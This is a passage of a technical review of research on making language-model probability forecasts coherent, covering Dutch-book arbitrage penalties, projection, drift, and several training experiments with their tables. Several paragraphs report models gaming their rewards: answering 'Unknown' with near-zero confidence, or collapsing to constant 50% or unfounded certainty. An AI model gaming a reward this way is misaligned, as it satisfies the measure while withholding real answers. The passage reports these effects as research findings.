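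| The same, reading ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| The same, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the answers coherent | +4.0% | −100% |

The methods that improved coherence most did not improve accuracy most. Removing the penalty for incoherence did not reduce the accuracy gain, while removing the reasoning eliminated most of that gain and hardly affected coherence. The reconciler was almost as accurate when given ten forecasts of the same question, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of its gain therefore seems to come from weighing more evidence rather than from the logical links between questions.

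Prompting a model to fix incoherent forecasts can make them less accurate, as the last row shows. GPT-5.1 received the questions, the first forecasts and the rules, and was told to choose the numbers that best matched its judgment. Its new forecasts satisfied every rule but were less accurate than the first ones. It had not seen the reasoning behind the first forecasts, so it may have replaced researched numbers with guesses.

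FutureSearch's repairs improved the average Brier score of all nine agents, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031. Four of the improvements were statistically significant, and the agents whose forecasts the reviewer moved most tended to gain most. But the reviewer reconsiders each forecast as well as making the forecasts agree, and the study did not test a reviewer who reconsidered each forecast on its own. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that looking at a question more times would help by itself.

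Dragonevskiy applied projection to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model without any training, using 206 pairs of statements about real facts, and measured accuracy as how often the model put more than 50% on the correct side. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for statements and their negations, but fell by 3.3 percentage points, from 50%, for pairs of wordings.

If a model gives a statement 90% and its negation 80%, it is right about exactly one of them. Projection changes the answers to 55% and 45%, so the model is right about both if the true statement had the higher number, and wrong about both otherwise. An accuracy above 50% therefore means that the true statement usually had the higher number, which explains the rise.

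Accuracy could fall for pairs of wordings because the theorem is about squared error, not about which side of 50% a forecast is on. Suppose a true statement gets 60% under one wording and 30% under another. Projection changes both to 45%, which lowers the total squared error from 0.65 to 0.605 but leaves the model with no correct answers instead of one.

### Coherent answers that are empty or overconfident

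A forecaster who gives every question 50% passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks. For example, it passes the negation check because the two answers add up to 100%. It fails only "split or", where 50% would have to equal 50% plus 50%, and the two conditional checks, where 50% times 50% would have to equal 50%. Those three checks had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. A check may be a better guide to accuracy when a forecaster can't pass it by answering 50% to everything, although three checks are limited evidence for this.

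Certainty also makes coherence easy, as with the forecaster who was sure that every share would rise 150%. To check whether the Qwen2.5 models owed their low arbitrage profits within one answer format to certainty, Dragonevskiy calculated the *informativeness* of each answer,

1 − H(p)/H(0.5), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

H is the entropy, which is largest at 50%. Informativeness is 0 for an answer of 50%, about 0.53 for 90%, and 1 for complete certainty. Most answers from the 7-billion-parameter model scored close to 1, and in every kind of check at least nine in ten scored 0.70 or more, meaning a probability of about 95% or above, or 5% or below. Some questions were about invented objects, for which there was often nothing to know. The smallest Qwen model was less coherent, but its informativeness was usually lower, between 0.3 and 0.7. Part of the apparent gain in coherence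 with size was therefore an increase in confidence.

SmolLM3, from a different family, did not follow this pattern. Its informativeness was 0.34 to 0.48 higher for real facts than for invented ones, so it was more confident where it could know the answer. Comparing informativeness on real and invented facts is a useful test because it can be done without outcomes, and a forecaster who always says 50% or is always certain would fail it.

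Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, found a similar problem in four small, now outdated models. Each model received a set of premises and gave the probability of "yes" for a statement and, separately, for its negation. If the premises establish neither the statement nor its negation, both answers should be "no", so Mohammad and Hasan counted a violation only when the two probabilities added up to more than 100%. They treated a model as committed to an answer if one probability was at least 60% and at least 10 percentage points above the other.

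Judged by violations alone, Qwen2.5-3B was the best of the four models, with an average excess of only 2.5 percentage points. But it committed to an answer on just 15 of 204 problems, because its two probabilities added up to only 11.5% on average. Mohammad and Hasan describe this as abstaining, but the model was confidently answering "no" to nearly everything, including most statements that followed from the premises. At the other extreme, TinyLlama committed on 79% of problems, and its two probabilities added up to 170% on average.

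A coherence score should therefore come with a measure of how much the answers commit to. Hess and Levine discuss one way to combine the two, from a method by Collin Burns and colleagues for finding a model's beliefs in its internal activity. If p and q are the probabilities of a statement and its negation, the penalty is

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term penalizes incoherence and the second penalizes indecision. Answers of 50% and 50% get a penalty of 0.25, while 99% and 1% get 0.0001. But 1% and 99% also get 0.0001, so the penalty doesn't favour the true statement over the false one. It would also penalize an honest 50% forecast of a coin toss. When training rewarded coherence without enough pressure to be right, Dragonevskiy saw models drift towards both constant 50% answers and unfounded certainty.

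Telling justified confidence from overconfidence requires comparing forecasts with outcomes, as the Brier score does. It penalizes forecasts that are coherent but uninformative or overconfident. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, and a forecaster that is always certain scores worse than that if more than a quarter of its answers are wrong.

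## Can training remove the incoherence?

Projection can repair only answers to questions that someone has already linked. Training changes the model itself, so it could make answers agree even between chats that share no memory, because every chat runs on the same network. In experiments so far, training has made small models much more coherent on the rules it targeted, but some runs made a model less coherent on other rules, or left it coherent but uninformative.

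### Training to forecast well

A model that learns to forecast accurately might become coherent as a side effect. The best possible forecasts from a given body of information all come from one probability distribution, so they cannot conflict.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, on about 52,000 questions that other language models had written from news articles. Most of the answers were names or places. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model answers each question several times and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The model gave its best guess and a probability q that it was right. A right guess earned 1 + [1 − (1 − q)²] and a wrong one earned −q², so at 80% confidence the model gained 1.96 or lost 0.64. They also trained it on 2,000 yes-or-no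 questions, which they scored with the Brier score alone. Each reward depended on one answer to one question, so the training never compared related answers.

They then ran Paleka and colleagues' ten checks on questions about events up to 2028. The table gives the average scoring-rule violation.

| Check | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 |
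| Ordering | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Or | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| And plus or | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| Split or | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| Two-step conditional | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| Average over a condition | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| All checks | 0.031 | 0.026 |

The overall reduction is 15%. The paper's main text gives 44%, which these figures do not support. The reduction is only 4% on the noise-based measure.

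The average violation of negation, the simplest rule, rose from 0.043 to 0.063. The first figure corresponds to answers of 50% and 70% for an event and its opposite, and the second to 50% and 74%. A model that had only learned to give lower probabilities to everything would show much of this pattern. If it lowered every answer by a tenth, two wordings of a question would still agree and a conjunction would stay less probable than its parts, but the probabilities of an event and its opposite would add up to 90% instead of 100%. The averages can't confirm this explanation because they don't show whether the totals were too high or too low.

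### Learning from a Bayesian program

Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that updates by Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) describes the task and examines the resulting models. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user and then learns which flight the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has a fixed taste for each feature, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, and picks the flight with the highest total when each feature's value is multiplied by the taste for it. The program starts with a probability for every combination of tastes, updates these probabilities after each choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected total.

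One copy of Gemma 2 9B learned from the program's recommendations, which were sometimes wrong. Another learned from the flights the user actually preferred, which is the more usual kind of training. On new problems, the first copy agreed with the program 84% of the time and the second 69%. The original model agreed with it about a third of the time, which was close to chance.

The imperfect teacher probably worked better because its recommendations depend only on what the assistant could know. After one round, most of the user's tastes are still unknown, and the flight the user chooses next is partly luck. The copy that imitated the program also learned better when to be unsure. Its uncertainty had a correlation of 0.61 with the program's, compared with 0.30 for the other copy.

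This is encouraging for updating, but it is only indirect evidence about stated probabilities. The models recommended flights, and nobody checked whether their probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to one. The task also has a short list of possible preferences and an exact right answer, unlike forecasting elections or wars. Andrews reports that Qiu and colleagues also found gains on new tasks.

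Reasoning training might also help. Tak and colleagues tested whether models' choices obey the axioms of expected utility theory, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. According to Andrews, they found widespread violations, but substantially fewer in models that used extra reasoning tokens. This difference could be due to the training, to thinking for longer before answering, or to both, and it was measured on choices rather than stated probabilities. The evidence on stated probabilities is less favourable, since o1-mini failed the negation check more than half the time despite its reasoning training.

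### Rewarding consistency itself

Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson showed in 2023 that a language model could make its probabilities more coherent by training on text it had generated. Their models had learned only from synthetic texts, so the result was mainly a proof of concept.

Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a training penalty. A program would generate sets of events with known logical relations, so training would not require knowing which events happened. A second model could search for questions that produce large conflicts between the stated probabilities. The sets could also include several wordings of each question, so that the penalty applies when the model gives different probabilities to paraphrases.

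The best book also shows how the answers should change. If the arbitrageur's stake on event i is bᵢ, a small increase in the stated probability pᵢ changes the profit by −bᵢ times that increase. To reduce the profit, training has to raise the stated probability for every contract the arbitrageur buys and lower it for every contract the arbitrageur sells, in proportion to the stakes. For Gemini's election answers of 50% and 55%, the arbitrageur sells half a contract on each result, so both answers should fall at the same rate.

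Training can reduce a penalty for incoherence directly if the tester reads probabilities from the model's token predictions, because these change smoothly as the network changes. If the model writes a number, the penalty has to serve as a reward in reinforcement learning instead. Andrews and Sarkar consider it attractive as a reward because it scores a whole set of answers exactly. The usual alternative, training another model to judge the answers, adds noise.

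Andrews argues that the main advantage of penalizing arbitrage profit, rather than using a list of selected checks, is completeness, since answers that allow no Dutch book cannot break any rule of probability. The practical drawback is that the profit depends only on the worst fault, so the penalty would correct only that fault until it had shrunk. A separate penalty for each small group of questions would correct faults in all the groups at once, but it would miss conflicts that appear only in larger groups. Andrews has not yet trained a model with the penalty.

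Pres and colleagues argue more broadly that many things people want from a model are requirements that its answers to related inputs fit together, and that developers should train for these directly. Their proposal covers coherence, but Dragonevskiy points out that one of their methods rewards agreement among repeated answers, a weaker kind of consistency that does not make answers to related questions coherent. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, repeated 95% of its answers exactly, but they still conflicted with each other.

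Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, recommend supplementing rewards for accuracy with rewards for consistency. They worry that models can too easily get forecasting questions right by luck. A model that reasons badly about a yes-or-no question still has an even chance of answering correctly, and when it does, training reinforces the bad reasoning. Checking the reasoning for consistency, or asking further questions related to the main one, would reduce the reward for a lucky guess.

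They also warn that training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% and 100%. Suppose the evidence in December gave a spacecraft a 70% chance of returning from orbit by June, and it did return. The recorded outcome is 1, and a model trained on the question often enough may learn to answer 100%. Certainty satisfies many of the rules of probability automatically, so this overtraining could even lower a model's incoherence score. Overtraining probably does not explain the improvement that Chandak and colleagues found, because their model also became better calibrated.

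### Answers that drift

A model can also contradict itself over time. Suppose it gives option A on a multiple-choice question a 60% chance of being its next answer, and it will see that answer before it gives another. If it picks A, its probability of picking A again rises to 70%, and if it picks something else, the probability falls to 45%. The average is still 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60%. A sequence of probabilities with this property is called a *martingale*. If the later figures were 80% and 55%, the average would be 70%, so one could expect the model to move towards A before it had learned anything. As in the earlier example of the candidate and the poll, someone who could buy a bet on A now and sell it later would profit from the drift.

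Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for this drift in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They had a model answer one question 100 times in a single response, and they recorded the probability it assigned to each option before each answer. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with a few *seed answers*, which the model had given to the same question in separate calls, removed much of the drift.

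They then trained each model to give, in its earlier answers, the probabilities it would otherwise have reached later. For each question, they generated many continuations and averaged the model's probabilities separately at an earlier and a later answer. Training moved the earlier average towards the later one, which was held fixed as the target. Because the target came from the model itself, this method needs no correct answers.

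The training questions all came from one test of common sense, but the drift also decreased on a science exam and a general knowledge exam. Accuracy hardly changed. With five seed answers, the trained Llama model scored 62.2% on general knowledge, 80.5% on science and 77.0% on common sense, compared with 61.2%, 80.5% and 78.0% when the original model answered each question once in the ordinary way.

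The effect on calibration was mixed. The table shows the calibration error, where lower is better.

| Model and method | General knowledge | Science | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, asked once | 0.246 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| Llama, five seed answers | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.197 |
| Llama, trained, five seed answers | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.067 |
| OLMo, asked once | 0.335 | 0.194 | 0.184 |
| OLMo, five seed answers | 0.151 | 0.148 | 0.236 |
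| OLMo, trained, five seed answers | 0.299 | 0.192 | 0.159 |

In three of the six comparisons, the untrained model with seed answers was better calibrated than the trained model. Kim and colleagues accept that removing drift does not guarantee calibration. They say that training makes seed answers unnecessary, but all their accuracy and calibration results for the trained models use at least one seed answer.

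A model can pass this test and still be incoherent in the sense of de Finetti's theorem. If it always answers "yes" with certainty to both a question and its opposite, its probabilities never drift, but an arbitrageur can sell it both contracts. The method steadies answers within a single response, where the model's earlier answers are in its context. It is unknown whether the method helps across separate chats.

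### Training against an arbitrageur

Dragonevskiy trained models directly against a Dutch book. The two-author theorem implies that training a model to imitate text will not make its probabilities agree across styles of question, so the training loss needs a term that compares one answer with another.

The first experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model. A control version learned only to give the right yes-or-no answers to factual questions. The other version minimized

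error on factual questions + λ × arbitrageur's profit,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty and was 1 here. The arbitrageur could bet on a statement and its negation, or on one statement in two formats, Russian yes-or-no and English true-or-false. For such simple pairs, the best bet is known in advance, so the arbitrageur did not need to learn anything. Dragonevskiy trained each version four times with different random seeds and tested it on statements that had not appeared in training.

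| | Untrained | Facts only | Facts and arbitrage penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit from negation | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Average profit between formats | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55% | 86% | 79% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 72% | 95% | 70% |

A median profit of 0.237 means that the probabilities of a typical statement and its negation added up to a total that differed from 100% by 47 percentage points. After training with the penalty, the difference was less than one percentage point.

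But the four runs behind these averages differed widely. One worked as intended, with 86% accuracy on facts and 98% on chains of comparisons, such as working out who is tallest from a series of pairs. Two others fell to chance on the chains. Dragonevskiy found that the collapsed models had become coherent in useless ways, either by giving nearly everything a probability of 50% or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

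The penalty allows both because neither gives the arbitrageur a profit. The error on factual questions was meant to keep the model's answers accurate, but it applied to a separate set of questions, so it did not constrain the model's answers about the statements in the bets.

### Adding an accuracy term

In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy added a penalty of 0.5 × (p − t)² for each statement in the bets whose truth was known, where p is the stated probability and the target t is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The target for the negation was 1 − t. Statements about invented objects had no target, because 50% is often the honest answer for them. Dragonevskiy also lowered the weight on the arbitrageur's profit to 0.3 and ran each version ten times.

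| | Untrained | Facts only | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit from negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit between formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set beforehand. Of the other two, one had clearly deteriorated and one fell one point short of the required 85% on chains. The difference in accuracy on facts is smaller than the usual variation between runs, so coherence caused no measurable loss of accuracy on this task, but the result does not show that it made the model more accurate.

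The accuracy term may not be the only thing that prevented collapse. This experiment also saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and kept the one that scored best on a mixture of accuracy and coherence, which would discard many collapsed models whatever caused the collapse. The lower weight on the arbitrageur's profit seems less important, because four runs with the original weight of 1 and the accuracy term also did well, with 95% accuracy on chains.

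Training affected the two kinds of incoherence very differently. The remaining profit between formats was 0.041, so the same statement still got probabilities about 8 percentage points apart on average. Gemini's election answers allow a profit of only 0.025.

To find out which term reduced the profit, Dragonevskiy trained another version with the accuracy term but without the arbitrageur. Its median profit from negation was 0.118, less than half that of the control. This is expected, because pulling a statement's probability towards 1 and its negation's towards 0 also brings their sum closer to 1. Adding the arbitrageur then cut the profit by another factor of about 80. Between formats, the average profit with the accuracy term alone was 0.137, slightly worse than the control's 0.116, so the improvement to 0.041 came from the arbitrageur.

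### An arbitrageur that has to learn

In those experiments, Dragonevskiy told the arbitrageur which statements were related, but in ordinary text it would have to work this out. A further experiment replaced the arbitrageur with a small neural network that divided its stake among eight possible bets. Four were genuine Dutch books, and four were decoys that paired a statement with the negation of an unrelated one and could never guarantee a profit. The network received the prices and some surface features, such as whether the statements contained a negation and how many words they shared, but was not told which bets were genuine.

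By the end of training, the bettor was placing 75% of its stake on genuine Dutch books, up from about 50% at the start. The language model that trained against it became as coherent as before. The median profit from negation rounded to zero, and the average profit between formats was 0.041. The model's accuracy on facts was 84%, but its accuracy on chains of comparisons fell to 74% and varied widely between the four runs.

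Dragonevskiy's conclusion that an adversary can find profitable books without anyone pointing them out is true only in a limited sense, because the network chose from a prepared list of eight. Counting shared words would largely separate a statement's own negation from the negation of something else, but it would not reveal that a forecast about a company's revenue conflicts with one about its market share. Finding links like that is the hard part of applying the method to an agent's real questions.

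### What happened at 7 billion parameters

The same settings worked less well on Qwen2.5-7B. Across four runs, the median profit from negation fell from 0.118 to zero, and the profit between formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, just short of Dragonevskiy's target of halving it. But one run dropped to 51% accuracy on facts and another narrowly failed the stability test, while the other two had neither problem.

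Dragonevskiy later either halved the weight on the arbitrageur's profit or raised the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8. All four runs stayed stable, with 76% to 80% accuracy on facts and at least 98% on chains. This suggests that the weights need adjusting for each model size. But the evidence is weak, because even if one run in four collapses, four runs in a row would all stay stable about a third of the time.

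### When ordinary training makes coherence worse

The control versions were trained only to answer factual questions correctly, with no arbitrage penalty. Their accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points, but the median arbitrage profit from negation also rose, from 0.237 to 0.331 in Dragonevskiy's first experiment and to 0.282 in the second. Average profits increased on questions that the training did not cover, from 0.070 to 0.118 for conjunctions and from 0.004 to 0.020 for sets like "A is taller than B, B is taller than C, A is taller than C". At 7 billion parameters, the procedure for keeping the best saved copy selected the untrained model in two of the four control runs.

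One possible reason is that training on a fact does not carry over fully to its negation. Suppose a model assigns 60% to a true statement and 50% to its negation. If training raises the first probability to 95% and lowers the second only to 40%, their total rises from 110% to 135%, although both are now closer to the truth. The forecasting model that Chandak and colleagues trained likewise became more accurate but less coherent on negation. Across different models, more accurate ones tend to be more coherent, but making a single model more accurate can evidently make it less coherent on particular rules.

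Rewards for accuracy can also produce uninformative answers. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded their model with the Brier score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. A correct guess at 5% confidence earns 1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10, so attempting difficult questions added little reward. Adding a full point for every correct guess cut "Unknown" answers to about 4%.

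### Do the gains carry over?

A model could pass a negation test just by learning that a certain phrase means "subtract from 100%". To check this, Dragonevskiy repeated the training on Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The training pairs expressed negation with a Russian phrase meaning "it is not the case that", and the test used a new one meaning "it is false that". The median profit was 0.0052, which corresponds to a mismatch of about one percentage point, compared with 0.126 for the control. The profit had been practically zero with the trained phrase, so a small part of the gain did depend on the wording. This is good evidence that the model learned more than how to respond to one phrase, but the test covered only one new phrase for one rule.

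Medians also make these results look better than they are. On Phi-3.5-mini, training reduced the median profit from negation almost to zero, but the average fell only from 0.221 to 0.076, because most pairs had become coherent while a minority were still far from it. The negation figures for the Qwen models are also medians, so those models could have a similar minority of incoherent pairs.

Dragonevskiy predicted that training on pairs of statements would carry over to new pairs but not to rules that link three. The prediction held for conjunctions, where the profit stayed at about its original level, but not for chains of comparisons. In all ten runs of the second experiment, the chains became more coherent than in the control, and the average profit against them fell from 0.0036 in the untrained model to 0.0015. However, there was little incoherence to remove, and the model had already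 seen the same comparisons, such as "higher than" and "longer than", in its training pairs. Dragonevskiy takes this as a sign that the benefit depends on the vocabulary rather than the form of the inference. If so, a model would need training on every kind of relation that its users ask about. The test statements came from the same templates as the training statements, so the experiments provide only weak evidence about ordinary text.

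If training could make each single inference nearly coherent, long arguments would be fairly safe. Let the *doubt* in a claim be one minus its probability, and suppose that the doubt in every conclusion exceeds the combined doubt in its premises by at most δ. In a chain of n steps, where each step relies on the previous claim and on at most m other premises with a doubt of at most ε each, the doubt in the final claim is at most

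doubt in the first claim + n(mε + δ).

Each step adds at most mε + δ, so the errors add rather than multiply. Starting from a claim at 95%, ten steps, each with one extra premise at 99% and a δ of 0.005, give the conclusion a probability of at least 1 − (0.05 + 10 × 0.015) = 80%. This theorem, which extends a result by the philosopher Ernest Adams, does not yet apply to any of the trained models. None of the training pairs involved inferences of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B". Before training, such inferences allowed median profits of 0.35 to 0.50 in the models that Dragonevskiy measured, although part of that may reflect the difference between "if" in everyday speech and in logic.

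The improvements hold across separate prompts. Dragonevskiy obtained each probability from its own prompt, so the models could not make their answers coherent by looking at an earlier answer and subtracting. But the models answered without reasoning first. A model that reasons at length before answering can reason differently in each chat, and training on the first token of an answer may not prevent that.

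Tsvilodub and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, Chandak and colleagues, and Dragonevskiy examined no models larger than 9 billion parameters after training, and a single author ran the only experiments with an arbitrageur. Much larger models make different mistakes, so the results may not transfer in either direction.

These studies also don't show whether any frontier developer trains its models to be coherent. If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google does, the training had not fully worked for the models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, which still gave conflicting answers in separate sessions. GPT-OSS-120B gave almost perfectly coherent answers when it saw all 14 questions about a stock at once. Those answers seem to be a suitable training target, and a developer could train the model to give the same ones when it sees the questions one at a time.
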